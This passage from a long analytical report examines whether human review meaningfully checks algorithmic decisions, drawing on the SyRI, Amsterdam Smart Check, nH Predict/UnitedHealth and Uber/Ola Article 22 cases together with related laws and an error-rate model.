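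A coalition took the state to court over SyRI. According to Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling*, it included the Dutch lawyers' committee for human rights (NJCM), two privacy organisations, a national council of benefit clients and two well-known writers, Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari. FNV, the country's largest trade union federation, joined the case on their side. They argued that SyRI turned ordinary people into suspects without reason. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned the judges in a written submission that SyRI threatened the rights of the poorest.

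On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court (2020) held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The state may interfere with that right for a good enough reason, and fighting fraud can be one. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020) reports that the judges found the government's interest insufficient to justify the intrusion and ordered the state to stop using SyRI. They also saw a risk of discrimination.

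SyRI only produced names for officials to investigate, so the government could point to human involvement at the next stage. The law still failed in court, because the case did not depend on who made the final decision. This precedent was more useful to campaigners than a right to a human reviewer, because it let them challenge the surveillance before anyone had lost a benefit. Risk scoring continued in the Netherlands. In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority complained that "very little has changed" and that government bodies still widely used ill-considered algorithms that discriminate, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

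### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model for screening applications for social assistance. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. When journalists at Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in January 2023, the city supplied them. It later ran the journalists' own tests on real cases and gave them the totals. The journalists published the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

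Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. These did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background, although some could act as proxies for them. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, which would have met one of the main objections to the childcare model. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home.

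Whether such a model is fair depends partly on how one counts its mistakes. These are the figures for the city's original version:

| Original Smart Check model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
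| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants by the fourth, because flags on them were more often wrong. As long as the groups differ in the share of applications that need investigating, all four measures can be equal across the groups only if the model never wrongly flags anyone. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

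The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, which experts then re-examined without any consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. In response, the city changed how much each past case counted in training, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and more to those whose cases had not. This removed most of the gap on the test data.

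From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, and new biases appeared. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the share that found a problem hardly improved. The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving the project.

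The excess investigations probably happened because the model's threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases counted as worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played some part because the trial lasted only three months.

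The best argument for continuing with such models is that somebody has to choose whom to investigate, and people choose unfairly too. Amsterdam's caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men. The city could not correct their bias by adjusting a threshold or reweighting training data, and it measured that bias only because it wanted a standard for the model. A model can be tested for bias before it affects anyone, and the city found and reduced one bias that way.

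The pilot supports the claim about caseworkers but not the claim that a model would do better. Before correction, Smart Check was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers, who seem to have wrongly investigated non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones. After correction, it looked fairer than the caseworkers when tested on old applications, but this did not last in live use. Because the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, nobody can say how they would have handled the same applicants. The model was also trained on past investigations, so it may have reproduced some of the caseworkers' prejudices. A fairer trial would have had the model and the caseworkers screen the same applications, with a random sample for comparison. Random selection can't favour a nationality or sex except by chance, though it would probably send investigators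 to more people who had done nothing wrong.

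## American health insurers: clinical staff held to an algorithm's prediction

nH Predict is software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, uses it to manage nursing care for private insurers. Its nurses and therapists can see the estimate and often know the patient, so they have the kind of information that the Dutch benefit officials lacked. Former employees say they still could not act on it.

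The patients are enrolled in Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) puts enrolment in 2023 at more than 30 million, over half of those eligible. The government pays insurers a fixed amount per member, so they keep more money if a patient leaves a nursing facility sooner. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a nursing facility stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

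### From the prediction to the end of payment

Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the software compares a new patient with a database of about six million others. The software then estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home she will need, and how many days she will stay.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the next steps. A care coordinator (a nurse, therapist or other licensed professional) uses the estimate to help set dates for reviewing the patient's stay. On each date, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. The coordinator cannot refuse payment. The medical director decides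 whether the patient still needs daily skilled care that, in practice, only a facility can provide. If not, the patient receives a notice that coverage is ending and can then appeal, leave, or stay at their own expense.

UnitedHealth says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. Its estimate of a patient's stay can still affect when payment stops, because it influences when someone reviews the case. A medical director may find one patient fit to leave on day 16, while a similar patient with a longer estimate has no review until day 24.

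In at least one case, a naviHealth medical director cited the software's estimate in asserting that a patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained the records of the patient, named Walter, for whom the software had predicted 16.6 days. The director cited that figure two days before her payment was denied. The Senate report describes what appears to be the same case, in which payment stopped on the 17th day of a stay that began in June 2019. naviHealth was then working for another insurer and did not yet belong to UnitedHealth, so the case is evidence about naviHealth's earlier practice rather than UnitedHealth's.

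### A margin of four hours

STAT also found that naviHealth judged its staff by how closely patients' stays matched the predictions. The company first set a target of staying within 3% of the predicted days and later narrowed it to 1%, according to *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024). The target made no allowance for differences in patients' health. Employees had to keep almost exactly to the predictions or risk dismissal, according to the STAT reporters' summary on the Online Journalism Awards page for *Denied by AI*.

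For a patient predicted to stay 16.6 days, a 3% margin is about twelve hours and a 1% margin is about four. The company set the target for stays overall, so one patient could stay longer if others left early. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, or 340 days in total. A 3% margin would allow one patient who develops an infection to stay ten extra days, while a 1% margin would allow only about three extra days across all 20 patients.

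The coordinator was allowed to approve those ten days, but every approval took her further from the target. If she referred the case instead, the physician was unlikely to help. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time. Amber Lynch, a former naviHealth employee, describes her role in a news report in the AI Incident Database: "I'm not an advocate, I'm just a moneymaker for this company." The coordinators were licensed professionals who had the patient's records and formal authority that they could not safely use. They gave in even though they had already concluded that the prediction was wrong, so automation bias does not explain their decisions.

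Comparing patients' stays with predictions can be justified, because nursing facilities earn more from longer stays and a comparison could reveal those that keep patients without medical need. But people recover at such different speeds that a 1% margin is far too narrow for this purpose. STAT's evidence includes internal documents and interviews with former employees, who may have been unhappier than those who stayed.

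### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. Potter reports that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, hoping to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict. Their *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used the 1% target to limit its employees' discretion.

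UnitedHealth replies that physicians, not software, made the decisions. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The plaintiffs do not deny that physicians were involved, but they say in the two sides' *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) that UnitedHealth forces nurses and physicians to "adhere precisely" to the software's prediction.

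In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith remain. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. The court will consider whether the company kept that promise, not whether each patient needed more care. If the evidence supports the plaintiffs, the court may have to decide whether a physician who signs a decision but is not free to change it has made that decision.

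The *Order* (2026) that the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota issued in March should produce better evidence than the press could get. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over records on whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and the work of its internal AI review board. UnitedHealth must also supply documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors. It may withhold the source code and underlying data, but the personnel records probably matter more than the code in a dispute about whether staff could disagree with the tool.

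The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gives around 6 December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to prices filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier.

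Potter reports that Humana, which also used naviHealth, is defending a class action on nearly identical facts. In a separate case, plaintiffs allege that a Cigna system let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If so, those doctors were rubber-stamping denials, whereas naviHealth's staff allegedly examined patients' cases and then had to ignore what they found.

### Why 90% is not an error rate

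The 90% error rate that many reports attribute to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed. They also allege, according to Kelly in *News Briefs*, that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If that means 0.2% of denials, patients would have appealed 200 of every 100,000 denials and won 180. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 were wrong, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 100%.

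The 200 are not a random sample either. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, or a relative who can handle the paperwork while they are ill. An appeal may also succeed because the facility sends a missing record, or because the insurer decides that a dispute isn't worth the cost.

nH Predict predicts the length of a patient's stay in days, so even a perfect count of wrong denials would not measure its accuracy. A fair test would compare its predictions for a random sample of patients with the stays that independent clinicians considered necessary. Comparing them with actual stays would overstate the software's accuracy, because staff had orders to make the two match.

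Better data exist for a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a nursing facility. Insurers usually require prior authorisation, which means they must approve the care before it begins. The health department's inspector general examined such requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) summarises the results. The table compares them with the lawsuit's figures and with Potter's figures for all Medicare Advantage prior authorisation. The last column multiplies the two before it.

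| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth, as the lawsuit alleges | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% |
| Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| All prior authorisation, 2023 | about 12% | over 80% | about 10% |

The insurers therefore reversed at least one in six of their refusals to admit patients to nursing facilities. Some of the patients who did not appeal must also have had good cases, though probably not 95% of them. According to DistilINFO, naviHealth handled about half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 12% across all the insurers, and 97% of appeals against its denials succeeded.

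### Denial rates in the Senate investigation

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Its majority staff found that UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of prior authorisation requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. The rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold, from 1.4% to 12.6%. 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests.

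These figures concern admissions, while the lawsuit is about ending stays that had already begun, so they cannot show that nH Predict cut stays short. They also do not prove that it increased refusals to admit. A 2022 naviHealth presentation describes coordinators using the tool to determine the best placement for hospital patients. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied the algorithm decided admissions. The company says coordinators have not used the tool in admission reviews since May 2023, and that medical directors never relied on it to refuse admission.

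More direct evidence comes from another UnitedHealthcare system, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. In tests in 2021, reviews took less time and clinicians denied more requests. The committee in charge heard that this was because the system had found evidence against approval that reviewers had previously missed. If so, the extra denials could have been correct. But the committee tentatively approved the system the next month, even though a higher denial rate alone did not show whether clinicians were better informed or just more compliant.

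Of the other two insurers, CVS kept its denial rate fairly stable but required prior authorisation for 57.5% more post-acute requests, while its membership grew by about 40%. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after it trained its reviewers on such requests. The subcommittee found no clear evidence of how far Humana used automation.

A UnitedHealthcare spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the report mischaracterised the company's practices and ignored Medicare criteria that require greater scrutiny of post-acute care (*UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*). In 2026 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to the three insurers that little seemed to have changed. In their letter to Humana, reproduced in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of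 Care* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal), they ask how often the company ends nursing facility stays, how many patients appeal and how many win. Assessing the claims about nH Predict would require these figures.

### Demands from patients, doctors and nurses

Patients' lawyers want insurers to base decisions on the patient's condition and her doctor's advice rather than on other people's records. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, a legal group for patients, has long complained that prediction tools lead to stricter decisions than Medicare's rules allow. Nursing home operators agree, though they also have money at stake. Clif Porter, president of their trade body, the AHCA, says the length of a stay is a decision for "the patient and their care team".

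In 2023 the American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, asked that human reviewers with relevant expertise and "no incentive to deny care" examine a patient's records before any denial. The condition about incentives addresses the problem at naviHealth more directly than a demand for a human reviewer alone would. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union, wants nurses to remain free to use their professional judgement, which a separate California law addressed in 2026. The union also fears that employers will replace nurses with software.

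### Federal guidance and state laws

In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, sent insurers guidance on algorithms. Insurers may use software to predict the length of a stay, but the prediction alone cannot justify ending payment. They must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets the criteria for care. This prevents insurers from stopping payment automatically on day 17, but it does not stop an employer from judging nurses by how often day 17 is the last day. The word "alone" leaves much the same gap as "solely" did in Europe's data protection rules. CMS proposed further safeguards on AI later in 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

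California went further with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. The state's doctors' association sponsored the bill. An insurer's software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about groups. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Regulators must be able to inspect the software.

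SB 1120 would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage. The California law also does not mention performance targets. UnitedHealth could argue that naviHealth already meets SB 1120's central requirement, since only its physicians issue denials.

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Texas prohibits automated systems from making a denial, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to personally review each denial made on medical grounds, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Of these rules, Arizona's comes closest to protecting a reviewer's freedom to disagree, but a regulator enforcing it would need to look at how the insurer evaluates and pays its medical directors.

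### Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare has rarely used prior authorisation. Potter counts fewer than 400,000 reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. But on 1 January 2026, CMS began testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The six-year pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers a limited list of services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. It does not cover stays in nursing facilities.

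Technology companies run the reviews. Their software may support an approval, but a licensed clinician must make every refusal. The pilot excludes emergency care. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, or provide the treatment first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. CMS can audit the companies.

CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. This gives them a reason to refuse care, as private insurers have, and the clinicians who must approve each refusal work for them. UnitedHealth describes a similar safeguard at naviHealth. Doctors can resubmit a refused request, which offers some protection against mistakes, but only if the doctor has time and the patient can wait.

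CMS will not be able to tell from savings and refusal rates whether the pilot's clinicians are free to disagree with the software. It could find out more by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones, and by checking whether the companies penalise clinicians who approve too much.

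## Uber and Ola drivers in court: how much human involvement the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions since 2018, so European drivers do not need to rely on a promise in a company's own documents, as the lawsuit against UnitedHealth does. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used Article 22 to challenge dismissals and to find out how software set their pay. The Amsterdam courts then had to decide how much a reviewer must do before a decision counts as human.

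### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic blog on constitutional law, sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision about an individual, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way.

A hypothetical driver in Rotterdam finds work through an app. She drives around a closed bridge, and the software treats the detour as an attempt to inflate the fare. If it then closes her account, it has made a decision about her. That decision has a legal effect because it ends her contract, and a significant effect because it cuts off her income. An automatic message reminding her to take the shortest route would probably not meet the third condition.

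A company may still automate a significant decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Legislation that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards.

As in the 1995 directive, the word "solely" leaves a gap. Read literally, Article 22 no longer applies if a clerk clicks "confirm" on every flag, and the driver loses both the prohibition and the safeguards. A company with an inattentive clerk would then have fewer duties than one that openly let its software decide. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities therefore do not count symbolic involvement. This still leaves open how anyone outside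 the company could find out what a reviewer actually did.

### From a fraud flag to dismissal

The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British trade union, supported the drivers, as did Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain the data that platforms hold on them. According to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), four drivers challenged their dismissal by Uber, six sought data from Uber and three sought data from Ola. Most of the drivers worked in Britain, but Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

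Uber told each of the four dismissed drivers that it had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of them learned what behaviour Uber meant, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. Uber also warned in an email that it might notify the police in certain circumstances.

Uber said that people had made these decisions. Its fraud software applied dozens of rules and sent a signal to a risk team in Krakow, Poland. Internal protocols required the team to examine other facts before confirming or ruling out fraud. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, adds that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found the human involvement meaningful.

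In the Ola case, the same court ordered the company to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. Uber's drivers were worse off than Ola's because Uber could cite human involvement by a team in Krakow.

Uber's stated procedure was better than the one for Dutch childcare benefit. The reviewers knew what the software had flagged, they had instructions to look further, and either of the two could prevent a dismissal. But the district court had only Uber's description of what the staff were supposed to do.

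### What the appeal court wanted to see

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four dismissed drivers. It held that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the dismissals were solely automated and broke Article 22. This overturned the lower court's finding (Turner, 2023).

Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome or what qualifications and knowledge the Krakow staff had. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, adds that the court had no examples or figures of cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, then based its decision on that conversation.

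The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and he did not dispute this. The court considered that enough to make real human involvement plausible.

The two courts differed mainly over proof. The district court accepted the review procedure as evidence that staff had followed it, while the appeal court expected Uber to show that they had. This matters to drivers because a driver can't know how long someone in Krakow spent on her file, whereas Uber has the case notes, the staff records and the number of flags that reviewers rejected.

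The court treated the interview as stronger evidence than it is. The interview shows that somebody listened, but not that this person could have kept the account open. A platform could respond to the judgment by having staff with no discretion make a five-minute call to every driver it intends to dismiss. The driver in the example could still use such a call to mention the closed bridge, which the software had no information about. The court's approach fits the argument for a hearing better than the argument that reviewers correct errors.

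Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, published in March 2026, calls for platforms to disclose some of this evidence before any dispute. The campaign group wants a public register of the algorithms that manage workers, in which the company would have to state how much authority each algorithm's oversight team has and what training the decision-makers have received. The register would not show how carefully the decision-makers handled a particular case, but a court could compare it with the company's account.

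### Pay, allocation and the right to an explanation

In the other two cases the court looked at smaller decisions. Uber's pricing system sets a fare for every trip, and a single fare may be worth only a few euros. The court found that together these decisions considerably affected drivers because they determined what drivers could earn. It ordered Uber to explain how it used profiling in setting pay and how it allocated work. Ola had to give information about its "fraud probability scores" and the earnings profiles it kept on drivers.

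Both companies objected that explanations would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that this could not justify withholding everything. Drivers were entitled to know which factors the software used and roughly how much weight each had, in enough detail to understand the reasons for a decision.

However, the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises the limit because software may play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Dutch ruling, the driver who had been given an interview could not insist on an explanation of the software that had flagged him, though he may have needed one as much as the other three drivers.

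The drivers won on appeal, but Uber did not immediately give them the information. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal ruling, and the ADCU reports that the court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties.

### Accounts that nobody reviewed

In another case against Uber, the regulator found that no one had reviewed the automated decisions. In 2020 the French human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to France's data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation and fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete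 absence of human intervention".

Uber disputes part of this, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters). It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board. No court had given a final ruling by October 2026.

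The fine also concerns when the review takes place. A reviewer who restores an account after four days may correct the mistake, but the driver has already lost four days' income. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first.

The non-profit foundation WIE International has brought a collective action over pay and the allocation of rides, covering drivers in seven countries since December 2020. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie (art. 3:305A BW)* cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that automated pay reduced hourly earnings for 48% of the Dutch drivers in the data, by an average of €7,508 a year. The foundation commissioned the estimate and gathered the data through access requests, and no court has tested the estimate. Drivers who request their data may also differ from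 other drivers.

### When a score counts as the decision

The person who decides may also work for a different company from the one that runs the software. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the score to banks. If only the bank's decision counted, SCHUFA could say it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

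The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with this problem in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. The evidence of such reliance, according to the law firm TLT, was that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" where the score was poor.

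If a platform buys fraud scores from an outside firm, and a manager closes the accounts of 97 out of every 100 drivers who score above 80, the scoring firm is probably making automated decisions, even though the manager signs each dismissal. If the manager investigated and kept 40 of every 100 accounts open, the score would look more like advice. The court did not say at what point a score stops being advice and becomes an automated decision.

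The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who never object, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. The scoring firm's decision could be unlawful even if the driver did not know about the firm. This removes a weakness that Bygrave had found in the 1995 directive.

The SCHUFA ruling raises the question of whether selecting someone for a fraud check also counts as a decision. In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) advised that agencies may select people automatically without a specific law if a person then meaningfully assesses each case. The agencies must also investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand, and reassess it periodically. The officials who checked childcare benefit applications would have struggled to assess cases meaningfully, because they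 did not know why the model had selected a family.

### What the company has to explain

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what explanation a person can demand for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she could not afford it. The court held that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

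The scoring firm could tell the driver that three long detours in a month had put her above the threshold and that two would not have. She could then show that the bridge had been closed on one of those evenings. A statement that "driving behaviour affects your score" would be useless to her. If a person really did make the decision, the case falls outside Article 22 and the judgment does not help. The EU AI Act only partly fills this gap.

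### Britain lifts the general ban

Britain has moved in the opposite direction. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a change from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The government wanted to make automated decisions easier, and Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes it calling the result a "more permissive framework".

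If the driver worked in Leeds, the platform could now close her account automatically without showing that this was necessary for a contract or that she had consented. It would have to tell her about the decision, let her respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asked. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a decision with only a token reviewer still counts as solely automated. But such a finding would have smaller consequences for a British platform than it had for Uber in Amsterdam. The platform would owe its drivers the four safeguards, whereas Uber's dismissals were unlawful. The Act also allows ministers to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

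In March, the UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft of its updated guidance. The legal directory Chambers explains that, for employers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. This can be hard to satisfy in hiring. If software ranks 500 applicants and a manager carefully interviews the top ten, nobody has considered the other 490. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

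In 2023, Worker Info Exchange had attacked an earlier version of the reform, a bill that lapsed before the 2024 election. The organisation said the bill would strip workers of the protections the drivers had just used in Amsterdam.

There is a reasonable case for the British approach. A ban encourages companies to hire people to click "confirm", which costs money and helps nobody. If the decision is openly automated and has a proper appeal, the driver at least knows whom to challenge. But an appeal protects only those who use it. Most people with Robodebt debts never appealed, and neither did most American patients whose insurers refused them a place in a nursing facility. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports a Dutch survey in which almost 40% of residents did not know they could ask for a person to step in. A driver who heard of the appeal only after finding other work would gain little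 from it.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. A company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The Commission said its aim was legal certainty.

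Under the current text, the driver can argue that a fully automated dismissal was unnecessary because an employee could have looked at her route. The amendment would take away that argument, although she could still ask for human intervention afterwards.

*Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission is moving away from the general ban. *The Digital Omnibus*, from European Digital Rights (EDRi), calls Article 22 a key safeguard against harmful automated decisions. In a position paper on the package's changes to the GDPR, EDRi (2026) argued that some should be dropped and that others were policy choices needing a full legislative proposal and democratic debate.

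The member states seem to have agreed at least in part. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft dated 20 February, revised the Commission's proposal. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22. The draft did not bind the European Parliament, which must also approve the final law. The EU had not adopted the amendment when the Dutch authority announced Uber's fine in August 2026. The EU's Platform Work Directive also gives platform workers more specific protection by requiring a human to make any decision to dismiss them.

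## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct machines

The Amsterdam judges asked whether Uber's staff had really been involved in dismissals, not whether they corrected the software's errors. Researchers can test whether reviewers correct errors if they know the right answers or can find out later how the people concerned behaved. The results mostly count against human review, though not because reviewers simply obey machines.

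### When review removes errors and when it adds them

Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. A reviewer can correct the wrong decisions, but she can also reverse correct ones. The reviewers in this table are invented.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs corrected (of 100) | Correct outputs reversed (of 900) | Errors left | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
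| Careful | 50 | 18 | 68 | 6.8% |
| Overconfident | 50 | 90 | 140 | 14% |
| Overrides 180 claims at random | 18 | 162 | 244 | 18% |

Suppose software produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer and an overconfident one both correct the same 50 errors, but the overconfident one also reverses 10% of the 900 correct outputs. She adds 90 errors and so does more harm than good. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of correct outputs that she reverses. Review lowers the number of errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *r* × (1 − *e*). In this example, a reviewer who corrects 50 errors must reverse fewer than 50 correct outputs.

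Reviewers find it harder to reduce errors when the software is more accurate. If only 2% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the careful reviewer, with the same skill as before, corrects 10 of the 20 errors but also reverses about 20 of the 980 correct outputs. That leaves about 30 errors, compared with 20 without review.

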